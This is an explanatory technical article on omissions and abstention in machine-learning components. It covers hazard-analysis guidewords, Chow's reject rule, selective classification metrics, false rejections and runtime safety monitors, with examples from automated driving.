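# Abstention, rejection and missing outputs from machine-learning components

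## What counts as a missing output from a learned component?

A learned component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Examples include the object detector in a car and a language model that an office program calls to sort incoming mail. Such a component can fail by giving a wrong answer or by giving none. Engineers who analyse hazards call the second failure an omission, meaning that an output the system needed did not arrive, whatever the reason. Machine-learning research mostly treats the same event as abstention, a way for a model to avoid errors by declining inputs it would probably get wrong. Both descriptions can apply to one event, because a model that declines a doubtful input avoids a possible error but leaves the rest of the system to act without an answer.

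*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) shows a camera image of pedestrians at a crossing, with coloured boxes around the people a detector found and the three it missed. One of the three stands partly behind a pedestrian the detector found, and trees partly hide the other two. A detector typically outputs a list of the people it has found and their locations. The list has no entry for a missed person and nothing to mark the omission, so the car's path-planning software receives the same input as it would if those three people weren't there.

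### From design intent to requirement

In safety engineering, a hazard is an undesirable situation that puts life at risk, and a deviation is a departure of an output from what the design intended. Missing the three pedestrians is a deviation, but it contributes to a hazard only if the car could hit them. *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Hawkins's guidance on automated driving, therefore uses "hazardous events", each of which combines a hazard with a particular operational situation.

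The chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the mid-1960s to search its designs for new plant systematically for deviations. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, describes how a study runs. A team of about six people, including the designers, the future operators and at least one expert from outside the project, picks a flow from the pipework drawing. They agree on the design intent, which is what the flow should do, and list the flow's attributes, such as pressure and temperature. They then apply a short set of prompts called guidewords, such as "no", "more", "less", "part of" and "reverse", to each attribute. Each pairing suggests a deviation. The team looks for plausible causes and works out the consequences, allowing for any protection already in the design. If a deviation has both a plausible cause and a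 hazardous effect, they consider changing the design. They also record harmless deviations, with the reason for accepting them.

Pumfrey borrows an example from a textbook, in which a pipe carries liquid hydrocarbon from storage through a settling tank to a reactor. Applying "no" to the flow gives "no flow". One possible cause is that the storage area has no hydrocarbon to send. The reactor then loses its feed, and polymer forms in a heat exchanger. The team asks for good communication with the storage area and a low-level alarm on the settling tank. The team notes that the same alarm covers a failed pump, which would also stop the flow. One requirement covers both causes because the alarm responds to the absence itself.

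The method has since spread well beyond chemistry. The International Electrotechnical Commission's guide, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), has worked examples on automatic train protection and emergency planning. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies the same pairing of guideword and attribute to systems with learned components.

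### Omission in software

Pumfrey's own adaptation for computer systems is SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). Information is now what flows, and he treats each transmission as a service that delivers one piece of information, with a particular value, at a particular time. Five guidewords describe how a service can go wrong. *Omission* means the communication never happens, and *commission* means one happens that the system did not require. *Early* and *late* mean the timing is wrong, measured against a clock or other events. *Value* means the data is wrong.

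These classes can overlap. An earlier classification by Ezhilchelvan and Shrivastava, which Pumfrey reviews, treats an omission as a delivery that is infinitely late or as one whose value is null. Most embedded computers run in fixed cycles, and for these Pumfrey distinguishes lateness from omission by the cycle in which a message arrives. A message that arrives after its due time but within the right cycle is late. If it arrives in the next cycle, it is an omission in the cycle that needed it and a commission in the cycle where it arrives. He also divides omissions by extent. A total omission leaves nothing, while a partial one leaves an incomplete record, and a signal that should repeat can drop out once, several times in a row, or every third time.

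The crossing image shows a partial omission, a list with three entries missing. It could also be classed under *value*, since the list as a whole is wrong. Pumfrey met this problem with ordinary data records and advises that either choice will do, as long as analysts treat similar cases alike. But the label affects the analysis, because an analyst tends to ask how wrong the list is under *value* and who could notice the gap under *omission*. For a detector, the second question is usually harder to answer.

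### Guidewords for perception

SHARD implicitly assumes simple flows, such as single numbers, but a camera image is much richer. Molloy and McDermid therefore went back to the full HAZOP list and reinterpreted it for perception systems. They dropped "before" and "after" because they care about what the car's internal model of its surroundings contains, not the order in which the entries arrived. They added "intermittent" because experience with real malfunctions suggested it was needed.

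| Guideword | Meaning for a perception system | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| No / not | The system fails to identify a relevant element of the scene | False negative |
| Less | It identifies fewer elements than are relevant | Several false negatives |
| Part of | It fails to identify an element that is there | False negative |
| More | It identifies more elements than are relevant | Several false positives |
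| As well as | It identifies an element that is not there | False positive |
| Other than / instead | It assigns the wrong class, e.g. static object for pedestrian | Misclassification |
| Reverse | A value changes sign, e.g. a pedestrian's direction of movement | Wrong value |
| Early | Identification comes sooner than safe behaviour needs, and may set off a needless response | Timing |
| Late | Identification comes too late for safe behaviour | Timing |
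| Intermittent | An element appears in some images and not in others, or its class keeps changing | Instability |

"No", "less" and "part of" all describe false negatives, where the system did not find something that was there. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge this overlap and suggest that, with experience, analysts might reduce these words to "false positive" and "false negative", perhaps keeping "more" and "less" for cases where the system miscounts objects of one kind.

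"Late" and "intermittent" are harder to simplify that way. In both cases the detector finds the object at some point, so a test that checks only whether it ever did so would record a success. Molloy and McDermid's example of "late" is the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, where the software identified the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. They concede that "intermittent" could count as a special case of "no" (it is close to Pumfrey's repeated and periodic omissions), but they want a separate word because it makes analysts look for the pattern.

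Other teams have used different guidewords. Hawkins describes a study of an automated lane-centring system that applied seven guidewords, including "loss of function" and "intermittent", to 24 functions and identified 113 hazardous malfunctions. He also notes that there is little guidance on adapting guidewords to automated driving, which is a reason to treat any one list as provisional.

A component's behaviour can deviate in many ways and still be safe. Molloy and McDermid say the behaviour at the crossing is arguably still safe, because the detector did find the pedestrian most exposed to risk. They also give two examples of false positives that differ in risk. A Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck, which was unlikely to matter because the false truck would disappear as the car drove on. Another Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, which could be hazardous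 if the car slowed unexpectedly in front of other drivers.

Analysts need to know the system's design and the road situation to tell the two kinds of case apart. Molloy and McDermid use the term "hazardous internal system state" only for a model of the surroundings that differs significantly from the real surroundings. The decision software has to act as if that model were true because it has no other source to check it against.

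### Five ways an output goes missing

Guidewords describe a missing output from the receiver's side and don't specify its cause. Tests of whole cars have the same limit. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road, and varied its clothing and the street lighting. *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* (Zino, 2025) reports that the Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. When the mannequin wore one of the reflective outfits, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down. An output went missing somewhere between the sensors and the brakes, but these results don't show where. For a learned component there are five possibilities, which differ in who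 can tell what happened.

The model may abstain, as when a classifier with a reject option declines an input instead of naming a class. Under Chow's rule, for instance, the classifier declines when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds a fixed penalty for declining. The component itself then signals that there is no answer, but the next stage can receive that signal only if the message format has a field for "unknown".

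A later stage may suppress the result. Detectors commonly attach a confidence score to each candidate object, and a filter then deletes candidates that score below a threshold. If a car's detector gives a pedestrian a score below the threshold, the planning software doesn't receive the detection, even though the model produced it. An engineer can find the detection afterwards if the software logs what the filter deletes.

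Sometimes the model never forms a detection at all, so the component has no low score to log and no other record of the miss. About the only ways to discover it are to check the output against another sensor or, perhaps weeks later, against the recording. The half-hidden pedestrians at the crossing may have been missed this way, or a threshold may have removed their detections, and the published image looks the same in either case.

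A late result is different again, because the answer exists and may be correct. The receiving software can detect the delay only if its designers gave it a deadline or a timestamp to check. Otherwise, it keeps using the previous value.

Finally, a language model may refuse a request because its rules or training rule it out. The refusal is usually a polite sentence, and a person reading it understands at once that there is no answer. But a program that requested a postcode receives a string of text, on time and without transmission errors, and may store the refusal as an address unless it checks the string's format.

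### Declared abstention and silent omission

Whether an omission is reported matters more to the rest of the system than what caused it. A declared abstention is an omission that the component reports, so the other parts can respond to the lack of an answer. A silent omission goes unreported, and the other parts may mistake it for a finding that nothing is there.

| | Declared abstention | Silent omission |
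|---|---|---|
| What the next stage receives | An explicit marker for "no answer" | A shortened list, an old value, or nothing |
| How it is likely to treat this | As unknown | As an empty road, or as no change |
| When a fallback (what the system does without a usable output) can start | At once, if the design includes one | Only after something else reveals the gap |
| A detector and a half-hidden pedestrian | "Object ahead, class uncertain" | No entry for that spot |

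Pumfrey traces the silent case in conventional software. One function fails to produce raw data, so a second function has nothing to filter and the data store keeps its last value. A third function reads the store. If it can detect that the data is not new, it can extrapolate from earlier values or raise a flag. If it cannot, it calculates correctly on stale data and the omission becomes a value error, because the result no longer matches the real situation. Much also depends on the communication protocol. Some protocols make the reader wait for new data, so a missing message halts it, while others let it take the last value written, which keeps the system running but hides the gap.

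Pumfrey's example of a vehicle speed sensor shows how much the harm from a missing signal depends on which component should have received it. If the sensor gives no signal, the software calculates a speed of zero. The engine controller loses some of its error checking, with no significant effect on safety. The gearbox controller may select too low a gear and possibly lock the wheels, although other safeguards would have to fail at the same time. He recommends detecting the loss, possibly by comparison with engine speed and load, and lighting a warning lamp, which in effect turns a silent omission into a declared one.

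An output is still missing even if the component reports that it is missing. Pumfrey points out that a function that detects and flags a fault may be meeting its specification, but the system has still departed from its intended behaviour. He ranks alerts and warnings last among possible remedies, after eliminating the hazard, making it less likely and reducing its effects.

The part that makes the declaration can also fail. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary from the US road-safety regulator, concerns Tesla's camera-based driver assistance. Tesla had added a separate function to detect when conditions such as glare degrade the cameras' view and warn the driver. The investigators identified nine incidents, one fatal. In the crashes they reviewed, the system did not recognise the conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately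 before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of the same type, and in each the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Those crashes combined a missing detection with a missing warning that detections had become unreliable.

These findings are provisional because NHTSA moved the case to a deeper engineering analysis in March 2026. Tesla concluded that a later update to the warning function might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

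## How does a model decide to abstain?

A component that can abstain needs a way to decide whether its answer is good enough to pass on. The standard method comes from machines that read printed characters, some of which were hard to recognise because of worn print and electrical noise. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated the choice between naming a character and rejecting it as a problem in statistical decision theory. He gave a weight to each kind of outcome (an error, a rejection, a correct recognition) and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. He returned to the problem in 1970, and the resulting decision rule is now called Chow's rule.

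### Chow's rule

Suppose a classifier has to assign an input to one of several classes, and the true probability of each class is known. A correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of e, and a rejection has a loss of r, where 0 < r < e.

If the classifier names a class with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is e(1 − p). This is lowest for the most probable class, so that is the only answer worth considering. Call its probability p_max. Rejecting the input costs r whatever the true class turns out to be. Answering is therefore at least as good as rejecting when

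e(1 − p_max) ≤ r

and dividing by e and rearranging gives Chow's rule: answer only if

p_max ≥ 1 − r/e.

With e = 100 and r = 5, the threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. If a smudged character is an "8" with probability 0.97, answering has an expected loss of 3, which is less than 5, so the machine answers. At a probability of 0.90, the expected loss is 10, so it rejects. About nine in ten of these rejections are false rejections, meaning that the machine declined an input it would have answered correctly. Rejecting is still better on average, because answering a hundred such characters would produce about ten errors, for a total loss of 1,000, while rejecting them all gives a loss of 500.

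Only the ratio r/e matters. Costs of 20 and 1 give the same threshold as costs of 100 and 5.

A model never rejects if the loss from a rejection, r, is too high relative to the loss from an error, e. With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the expected loss from answering is never above e/2. Once r/e reaches 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 or lower and every input passes it. With ten classes, the highest probability can be as low as 0.1, so the model stops rejecting entirely only when r/e reaches 0.9.

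The rule in this form treats all errors as equally bad. The general version calculates the expected loss of each possible answer and gives the answer with the smallest, or rejects if that loss exceeds r. Suppose the loss is 100 for missing a pedestrian, 2 for a false alarm and 5 for a rejection, and the probability that a shape is a pedestrian is 0.1. Answering "no pedestrian" has an expected loss of 10, and answering "pedestrian" has an expected loss of 1.8. The best decision is therefore "pedestrian", even though that class is much less likely. A threshold on the highest probability would lead the model to answer "no pedestrian" or reject.

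Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct, which is a harder condition to meet because a trained model only has estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when those estimates contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which helps if, say, a model is systematically overconfident about one class.

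### Coverage and selective risk

Engineers need a way to judge a reject option on real data, where nobody knows the true probabilities. The usual approach uses two quantities. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model gives an answer. Selective risk is the average loss on those answered inputs, so if every error counts as 1, it is simply the error rate among the answers:

coverage = answered inputs ÷ all inputs

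selective risk = total loss on answered inputs ÷ answered inputs

The table lists ten invented predictions from highest to lowest confidence score. The last two columns of each row give the coverage and selective risk if the model answers the input in that row and every input above it, and rejects the rest.

| Input | Score | Correct? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Yes | 10% | 0% |
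| 2 | 0.98 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | Yes | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.96 | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.93 | No | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 6 | 0.90 | Yes | 60% | 1/6 ≈ 17% |
| 7 | 0.84 | Yes | 70% | 1/7 ≈ 14% |
| 8 | 0.75 | No | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
| 9 | 0.66 | Yes | 90% | 2/9 ≈ 22% |
| 10 | 0.52 | No | 100% | 3/10 = 30% |

A threshold of 0.95 gives 40% coverage and no errors. At the costs used earlier, the six rejections cost 30 in total, whereas answering everything would cost 300 because of the three errors. But three of the six rejected answers were correct.

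Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. It usually rises to the right, because lowering the threshold lets in less certain answers. This curve also dips in places, because each correct answer added after the confident mistake on input 5 lowers the selective risk.

The shape of the curve depends on the order of the scores, not their values. If the same model had ranked its three mistakes last, it could have answered seven inputs without an error. Its selective risk, averaged over the ten rows, would have been about 6.5% instead of 12.8%, with the same answers. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) studies this gap between a real model's curve and the ideal one, and explains why calibration alone cannot close it. Calibration adjusts the scores so that, for example, answers scored 0.9 are right about 90% of the time, but it can easily leave a mistake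 ranked above a correct answer.

### Choosing a limit instead of a cost

Chow's rule needs a rejection cost on the same scale as the cost of an error. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) doubt that anyone could set meaningful costs for disengaging an autopilot. Two other formulations don't need these costs because they use coverage and selective risk directly.

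In the bounded-improvement model, the best classifier is the one with the highest coverage whose selective risk stays within a set limit. In the table, a risk limit of 15% allows seven answers. In the bounded-abstention model, the best classifier is the one with the lowest selective risk that meets a minimum coverage. With a minimum of 50%, the best choice is again seven answers, because the risk at 70% coverage happens to be lower than at 50% or 60%. Chow's 1957 paper described something close to this second model, minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate.

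Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that these three problems lead to the same kind of optimal strategy. For each input, the classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected loss. It gives that answer if the expected loss is below a cut-off and rejects if it is above. If the loss equals the cut-off, the classifier may have to choose at random between answering and rejecting.

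The best strategy is to answer the inputs with the lowest chance of error, up to some cut-off, and reject the rest. Suppose a strategy instead answers some inputs with a 20% chance of error and rejects an equally common group with a 10% chance. Swapping the two groups would lower the risk and leave coverage unchanged, so the original strategy cannot be optimal.

The random choice matters when many inputs have exactly the same expected loss. If half of all inputs have a 2% chance of error and the other half 10%, a coverage of exactly 75% means answering all of the first group and a random half of the second. This is mathematically valid but would be odd in a car, where the same picture could produce an answer on one drive and a rejection on the next. When expected losses vary continuously, exact ties have zero probability, so no random choice is needed.

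The three formulations can still give different cut-offs. Chow's rule compares each input's chance of error with a cut-off equal to the rejection cost relative to the cost of an error. A limit on selective risk applies to the average over all answered inputs, so individual answers can exceed it. If half the inputs have a 1% chance of error and the rest 9%, the average is 5%, and a classifier with a 5% risk limit may answer all of them. Chow's rule with e = 100 and r = 5 would reject the riskier half.

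The proof also assumes that the joint probability distribution of inputs and classes is known, which it never is in practice. Franc and colleagues show that the cut-off result holds more generally. For any fixed classifier, however poor, the best way to reject is still to reject inputs on which that classifier's expected loss is above a cut-off. A score that puts inputs in the same order works just as well. The remaining task is to estimate such a score and find the right cut-off from data.

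Geifman and El-Yaniv give a method for choosing the confidence threshold. The user sets a maximum error rate for the answered examples and a small probability of exceeding it. The algorithm sorts a labelled sample by confidence and searches for a threshold, halving the range at each step. At each threshold it tries, it counts the errors among the answered examples and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, allowing for sampling error and the number of thresholds tried. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, they set the maximum error rate at 1% and the probability of exceeding it at 0.1%. On held-out test images, the classifier answered 79% and got 0.92% of those answers wrong.

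That guarantee covers future inputs only if they come from the same distribution as the sample. It does not cover kinds of input that are new to the model.

### Ambiguous and novel inputs

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for rejecting an input. The first, ambiguity rejection, applies when the input lies in a region where the model cannot recover the right relationship between inputs and classes. Sometimes the classes overlap, as when a smudged character could be a 3 or an 8. More training data won't help, because the input doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart. At other times the model is too simple, as when it draws a straight boundary between classes that a curve separates.

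Novelty rejection applies to an input that is very different from the training examples. Such inputs can occur because the training set left out a situation, a sensor broke, or the world changed after the data was collected. An attacker can also construct them.

Chow's rule covers only ambiguity. It assumes the class probabilities are known, so an unfamiliar input can't make them wrong. An ordinary classifier has much the same limitation, because it learns how likely each class is for a given input but not how common that input is. A cat-or-dog classifier given a photograph of a kangaroo still has to divide a total probability of one between "cat" and "dog". Its training doesn't prevent it from assigning 0.99 to "dog", and a threshold of 0.95 would then accept that answer.

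Detecting novelty therefore requires measuring how close an input is to the training data, for instance by its distance from the nearest training examples. A separate filter can do this before the classifier runs. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, such a filter works with any classifier, saves computation, and keeps the reason for a rejection clear. But it has no access to the classifier's output and can't learn much from the classifier's mistakes, so designers rarely use it to detect ambiguity. A model of the full joint distribution could in principle detect both ambiguity and novelty, but estimating one for data as complicated as images is very hard.

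A system can combine two rejectors by declining any input that either one declines. When an input triggers both, this loses the reason for declining. That reason can be useful because viewing an ambiguous shape from another angle might resolve it, while a novel shape casts doubt on everything the model reports about it.

### What deep networks do in practice

The simplest method uses numbers the network already produces. The last layer of a typical classifier computes one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their sum. Raw scores of 5, 2 and 1 become about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The largest number, here 0.94, serves as the confidence score, so the model would abstain if the threshold were 0.95.

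Applying Chow's rule directly to a softmax score of 0.94 treats the score as a probability, which some researchers object to. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method doesn't require this because it uses only the ranking of the scores. For a target coverage of 80%, an engineer sets the threshold so that 20% of held-out inputs score below it. A threshold chosen this way doesn't reflect how bad an error is compared with an abstention.

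Other ways to obtain a score take more computation. One is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much its output varies. In the 2017 experiments, dropout did about as well as softmax on small images but worse on the much larger ImageNet collection, where its error rate at 60% coverage was above 20%, compared with 10% for softmax.

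In all these methods, the network learns to classify every input, including the ones it will later reject. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) instead train the classifier and the rejector together. They compare two students preparing for an exam that covers ten topics but lets each student choose which five questions to answer. The student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than the one who studies all ten.

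SelectiveNet is a network with a shared body and three outputs, or heads. The prediction head predicts a class. The selection head outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers if that number exceeds a threshold, initially 0.5. Training minimises the average loss on the selected examples, plus a penalty that grows with the square of any shortfall below the target coverage. Without the penalty, the network could reduce its loss by selecting hardly anything. The auxiliary head learns to classify all the examples and is used only during training. Geifman and El-Yaniv found this head essential because without it the network focuses on a subset of the examples before it has learned useful features, and overfits to the wrong subset.

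On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for a softmax threshold. Broader evidence is less encouraging for trained rejectors. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and found no clear winner, and most differences were not statistically significant. Some of the networks compared were trained as SelectiveNets but used the softmax score instead of the selection head when run, so a network can be trained with a selection head without using it to decide when to abstain. The comparison also included methods that add an "abstain" class to the classifier and use a loss function that rewards the network for assigning some probability to that class when an example is hard.

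Training for a target coverage does not guarantee reaching it. When Geifman and El-Yaniv aimed for 75% using the training data alone, SelectiveNet answered 80% of the test images and the softmax method only 64%. Networks tend to be more confident about images they have trained on, which would explain why a softmax threshold set on those images rejects too many new ones. They correct the coverage by resetting the threshold on fresh images, which don't need labels because coverage doesn't depend on which answers are right. With 5,000 such images, their formula gives a 99.9% probability that the true coverage is within about 2.8 percentage points of the target.

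Conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of one. Suppose an engineer has 99 labelled examples that the network did not train on and wants the set to contain the true class at least 90% of the time. For each example, the engineer calculates one minus the softmax score of the true class, which measures how badly the network did on that example. The 90th smallest of these values becomes the limit. If it is 0.6, the set for a new input includes every class with a softmax score of at least 0.4. Scores of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 give a set with one class, and scores of 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03 give a set with two.

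The set can serve as a reject option if the model answers when it contains exactly one class and otherwise abstains. Two or more classes suggest ambiguity, and the next stage can use the set to see which classes are still possible. An empty set might come from a novel input that fits no class well, or from a familiar kind of ambiguous input with scores such as 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, which also produce an empty set here.

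*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to give error guarantees that don't depend on a particular form of distribution. The basic 90% guarantee still needs care, because it applies to all the sets together and not to the answers that survive rejection. Among 1,000 inputs, 100 sets may miss the true class. If only 400 sets contain a single class and all the misses fall among them, a quarter of the answers are wrong. The guarantee also requires new inputs to resemble the calibration examples statistically, so like the risk limit earlier it doesn't extend to novel ones. (Papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" for the share of sets that contain the true class, which has nothing to do with how often a model answers.)

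### What happens after a rejection

None of this theory describes the fallback that follows a rejection. In Chow's rule, r represents everything that happens next, whether a clerk reads the character or a car brakes in traffic. Hendrickx and colleagues note that most work treats this rejection cost as a constant, even though it can vary with the situation. The formulations without a rejection cost don't include even that number. Selective risk excludes rejected inputs, so a model that declined every difficult crossing would score very well on it.

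Pugnana and colleagues give the example of a bank whose model passes difficult loan applications to a human expert or to a slower model that uses more data. Learning to defer is the field that trains models with such a recipient in mind. Whether the recipient is a person or a model, someone has to build a way to deliver each case and signal that it has arrived.

Chow's calculation depends on what happens after a rejection. With the original losses of 100 for an error and 5 for a rejection, suppose a shape is a pedestrian with probability 0.9. Answering "pedestrian" has an expected loss of 10, so the model rejects, with a loss of 5. But if the rejection only deletes the entry from a list of detected objects, the planning software continues as though the model had answered "no pedestrian", and the expected loss is 90.

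## How often do models withhold correct answers?

A threshold strict enough to reject most of a model's errors will usually reject some correct answers too. The false-rejection rate is the share of a model's correct answers that the threshold rejects. In the earlier example, seven of the ten predictions were correct, and a threshold of 0.95 rejected three of those seven, so the rate was 3/7, or 43%.

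Studies more commonly report selective risk at some level of coverage. The false-rejection rate follows from those two numbers if the study also gives the model's full accuracy, meaning its accuracy when it answers everything:

false-rejection rate = 1 − (coverage × accuracy on answered inputs) ÷ full accuracy

For the ten predictions, this is 1 − (0.4 × 1) ÷ 0.7, which is again 43%.

Some false rejections are unavoidable when a model's coverage is lower than its accuracy on all inputs. A model that is right on 95 of 100 inputs but answers only 80 has to reject at least 15 correct answers, even if all five of its errors are among the rejected inputs. Its false-rejection rate is therefore at least 15/95, or about 16%. If coverage is at least as high as accuracy on all inputs, a model could avoid false rejections altogether by ranking every correct answer above every error.

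### How far real models fall short

The remaining false rejections come from imperfect ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real models with an ideal one that has the same full accuracy, a, but accepts all its correct answers before any of its errors. At coverage c, the ideal model's accuracy on answered inputs is 100% if c is at most a, and a/c if c is higher. The gap, Δ(c), is the ideal accuracy minus the real one. It follows from these definitions that, as a share of all inputs,

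false rejections = max(a − c, 0) + c × Δ(c)

where the first term is the unavoidable part. With the ten predictions at 50% coverage, the unavoidable part is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The real accuracy is 80% instead of 100%, so the second term is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Three of the ten inputs are therefore false rejections, and a better ranking would have saved one of them.

Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of errors from several sources. Some inputs are ambiguous, so no model could predict their labels reliably. The model may be too simple for the task, or its scores may rank hard inputs above easy ones. A small test sample adds random variation, and incomplete training or a change in the data after training adds further error. Because these sources interact (a larger network often both classifies and ranks better), it is hard to say how much of a gap each one causes.

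The experiments varied the sources one at a time. Larger networks came closer to the ideal curve than a small one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and on a set of car photographs. As expected, ambiguity also mattered, and accuracy at the same coverage was lower on photographs whose labels people disagreed about.

Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether calibration helps a model abstain. Many calibration methods don't change how inputs rank by confidence, so they can't change which inputs the model rejects at a given coverage. Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a partial exception. It divides all the raw scores by one number before the softmax step, which can change the ranking slightly. Suppose one input has raw scores of 2, 1 and −10 and another has 2, 0.2 and 0.2. Their confidence scores are 0.73 and 0.75. Dividing the raw scores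 by 2 changes the confidence scores to 0.62 and 0.55, so the first input now ranks higher.

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling greatly improved the calibration of the confidence scores but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most. The gap grew when the test data differed from the training data, as with tissue images from a different hospital. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that in such cases abstention no longer separates easy inputs from hard ones, so a threshold that worked in testing may let through confident errors in use.

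### Unequal effects on groups

An average false-rejection rate can hide large differences between groups of people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstention on five datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading clues. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, some of whom may not have been diagnosed yet.

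Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but results varied for the worst group, the one with the lowest initial accuracy. On celebrity photographs, where the model identified hair colour and the groups combined hair colour with gender, the worst group's accuracy fell. On three datasets, including the X-rays, worst-group accuracy both rose and fell as abstention increased. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

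Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. The model abstains when the margin is near zero. Suppose the margins in two groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0.5 in the first group and −0.5 in the second. If the model answers everything, it is right 69% of the time in the first group and 31% in the second. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 1, it answers 38% of the inputs in each group, and its accuracy on those inputs is 82% in the first group and 18% in the second. The false-rejection rates are 55% and 78%, so the group with more errors loses a larger share of its correct answers.

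To check whether abstention itself was the cause, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a reference that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers overall but chose them at random, regardless of group. The real models were less accurate than this reference on the worst-performing group. A training method that uses group labels to even out accuracy largely fixed the problem, and abstention then improved accuracy for every group. But developers can use that method only if they know which group each training example belongs to.

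### The dispute over summary scores

Researchers who compare selective classifiers often want one number to summarize the risk-coverage curve. The most common is the area under the curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC puts far too much weight on a few confident errors. Selective risk divides errors by the number of answered inputs, which is very small at the start of the curve.

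The ten predictions have an average selective risk of 12.8%, with the most confident error in fifth place. If that error moves to first place and the four correct answers above it each move down one, the average rises to 33.7%.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing by all inputs instead, and call the result generalized risk. Its average, AUGRC, rises only from 10% to 14% in the same example. For a large test set, AUGRC equals half the probability that two randomly drawn inputs are either both errors or one error and one correct answer, with the error scored higher.

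In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the top three changed on five of the datasets when AUGRC was used instead of AURC. On CIFAR-10, AURC gave a dropout method a better score than a competitor with higher accuracy and better ranking. The cause was a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. AURC is still in use. For example, *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) studies how to estimate it from limited data.

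Like selective risk, generalized risk does not penalize rejecting correct answers, so a model that rejects everything gets a perfect score of zero. False rejections affect the averages only indirectly, because when a correct answer is ranked too low, an error is usually ranked too high.

The AUROC, which some researchers recommend instead, is more closely related to false rejections. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen error. It also equals the area under a curve that plots the share of correct answers kept, which is one minus the false-rejection rate, against the share of errors kept. But AUROC ignores accuracy, so a model that is right 60% of the time can have the same AUROC as one that is right 99% of the time. All three metrics average over many thresholds, so none of them gives the false-rejection rate at the threshold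 a system uses. Calculating that rate requires the coverage and selective risk at that threshold, along with the model's full accuracy.

### Monitors that reject a model's output

Some systems use a runtime monitor, a component separate from the model, to look for signs that an output is unreliable, rather than relying on the model's own confidence. Many monitors check whether the input looks unfamiliar. If the monitor raises an alert, the system discards the output or switches to a fallback.

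Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, object that coverage and selective risk can't express the harm a wrong rejection does. They propose three measures, each an average over the test inputs:

- Safety gain is the system's safety with the monitor minus its safety without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety of a system with a perfect model minus the safety of the monitored system.
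- Availability cost is the progress the system makes on its task without the monitor minus its progress with it.

Engineers have to define "safety" and "progress" for each system. In the simplest version, only errors the monitor accepts are harmful, and only correct answers it accepts are useful. Safety gain is then the share of all inputs that are rejected errors, residual hazard is the share that are accepted errors, and availability cost is the share that are rejected correct answers. Dividing availability cost by the model's accuracy on all inputs gives the false-rejection rate.

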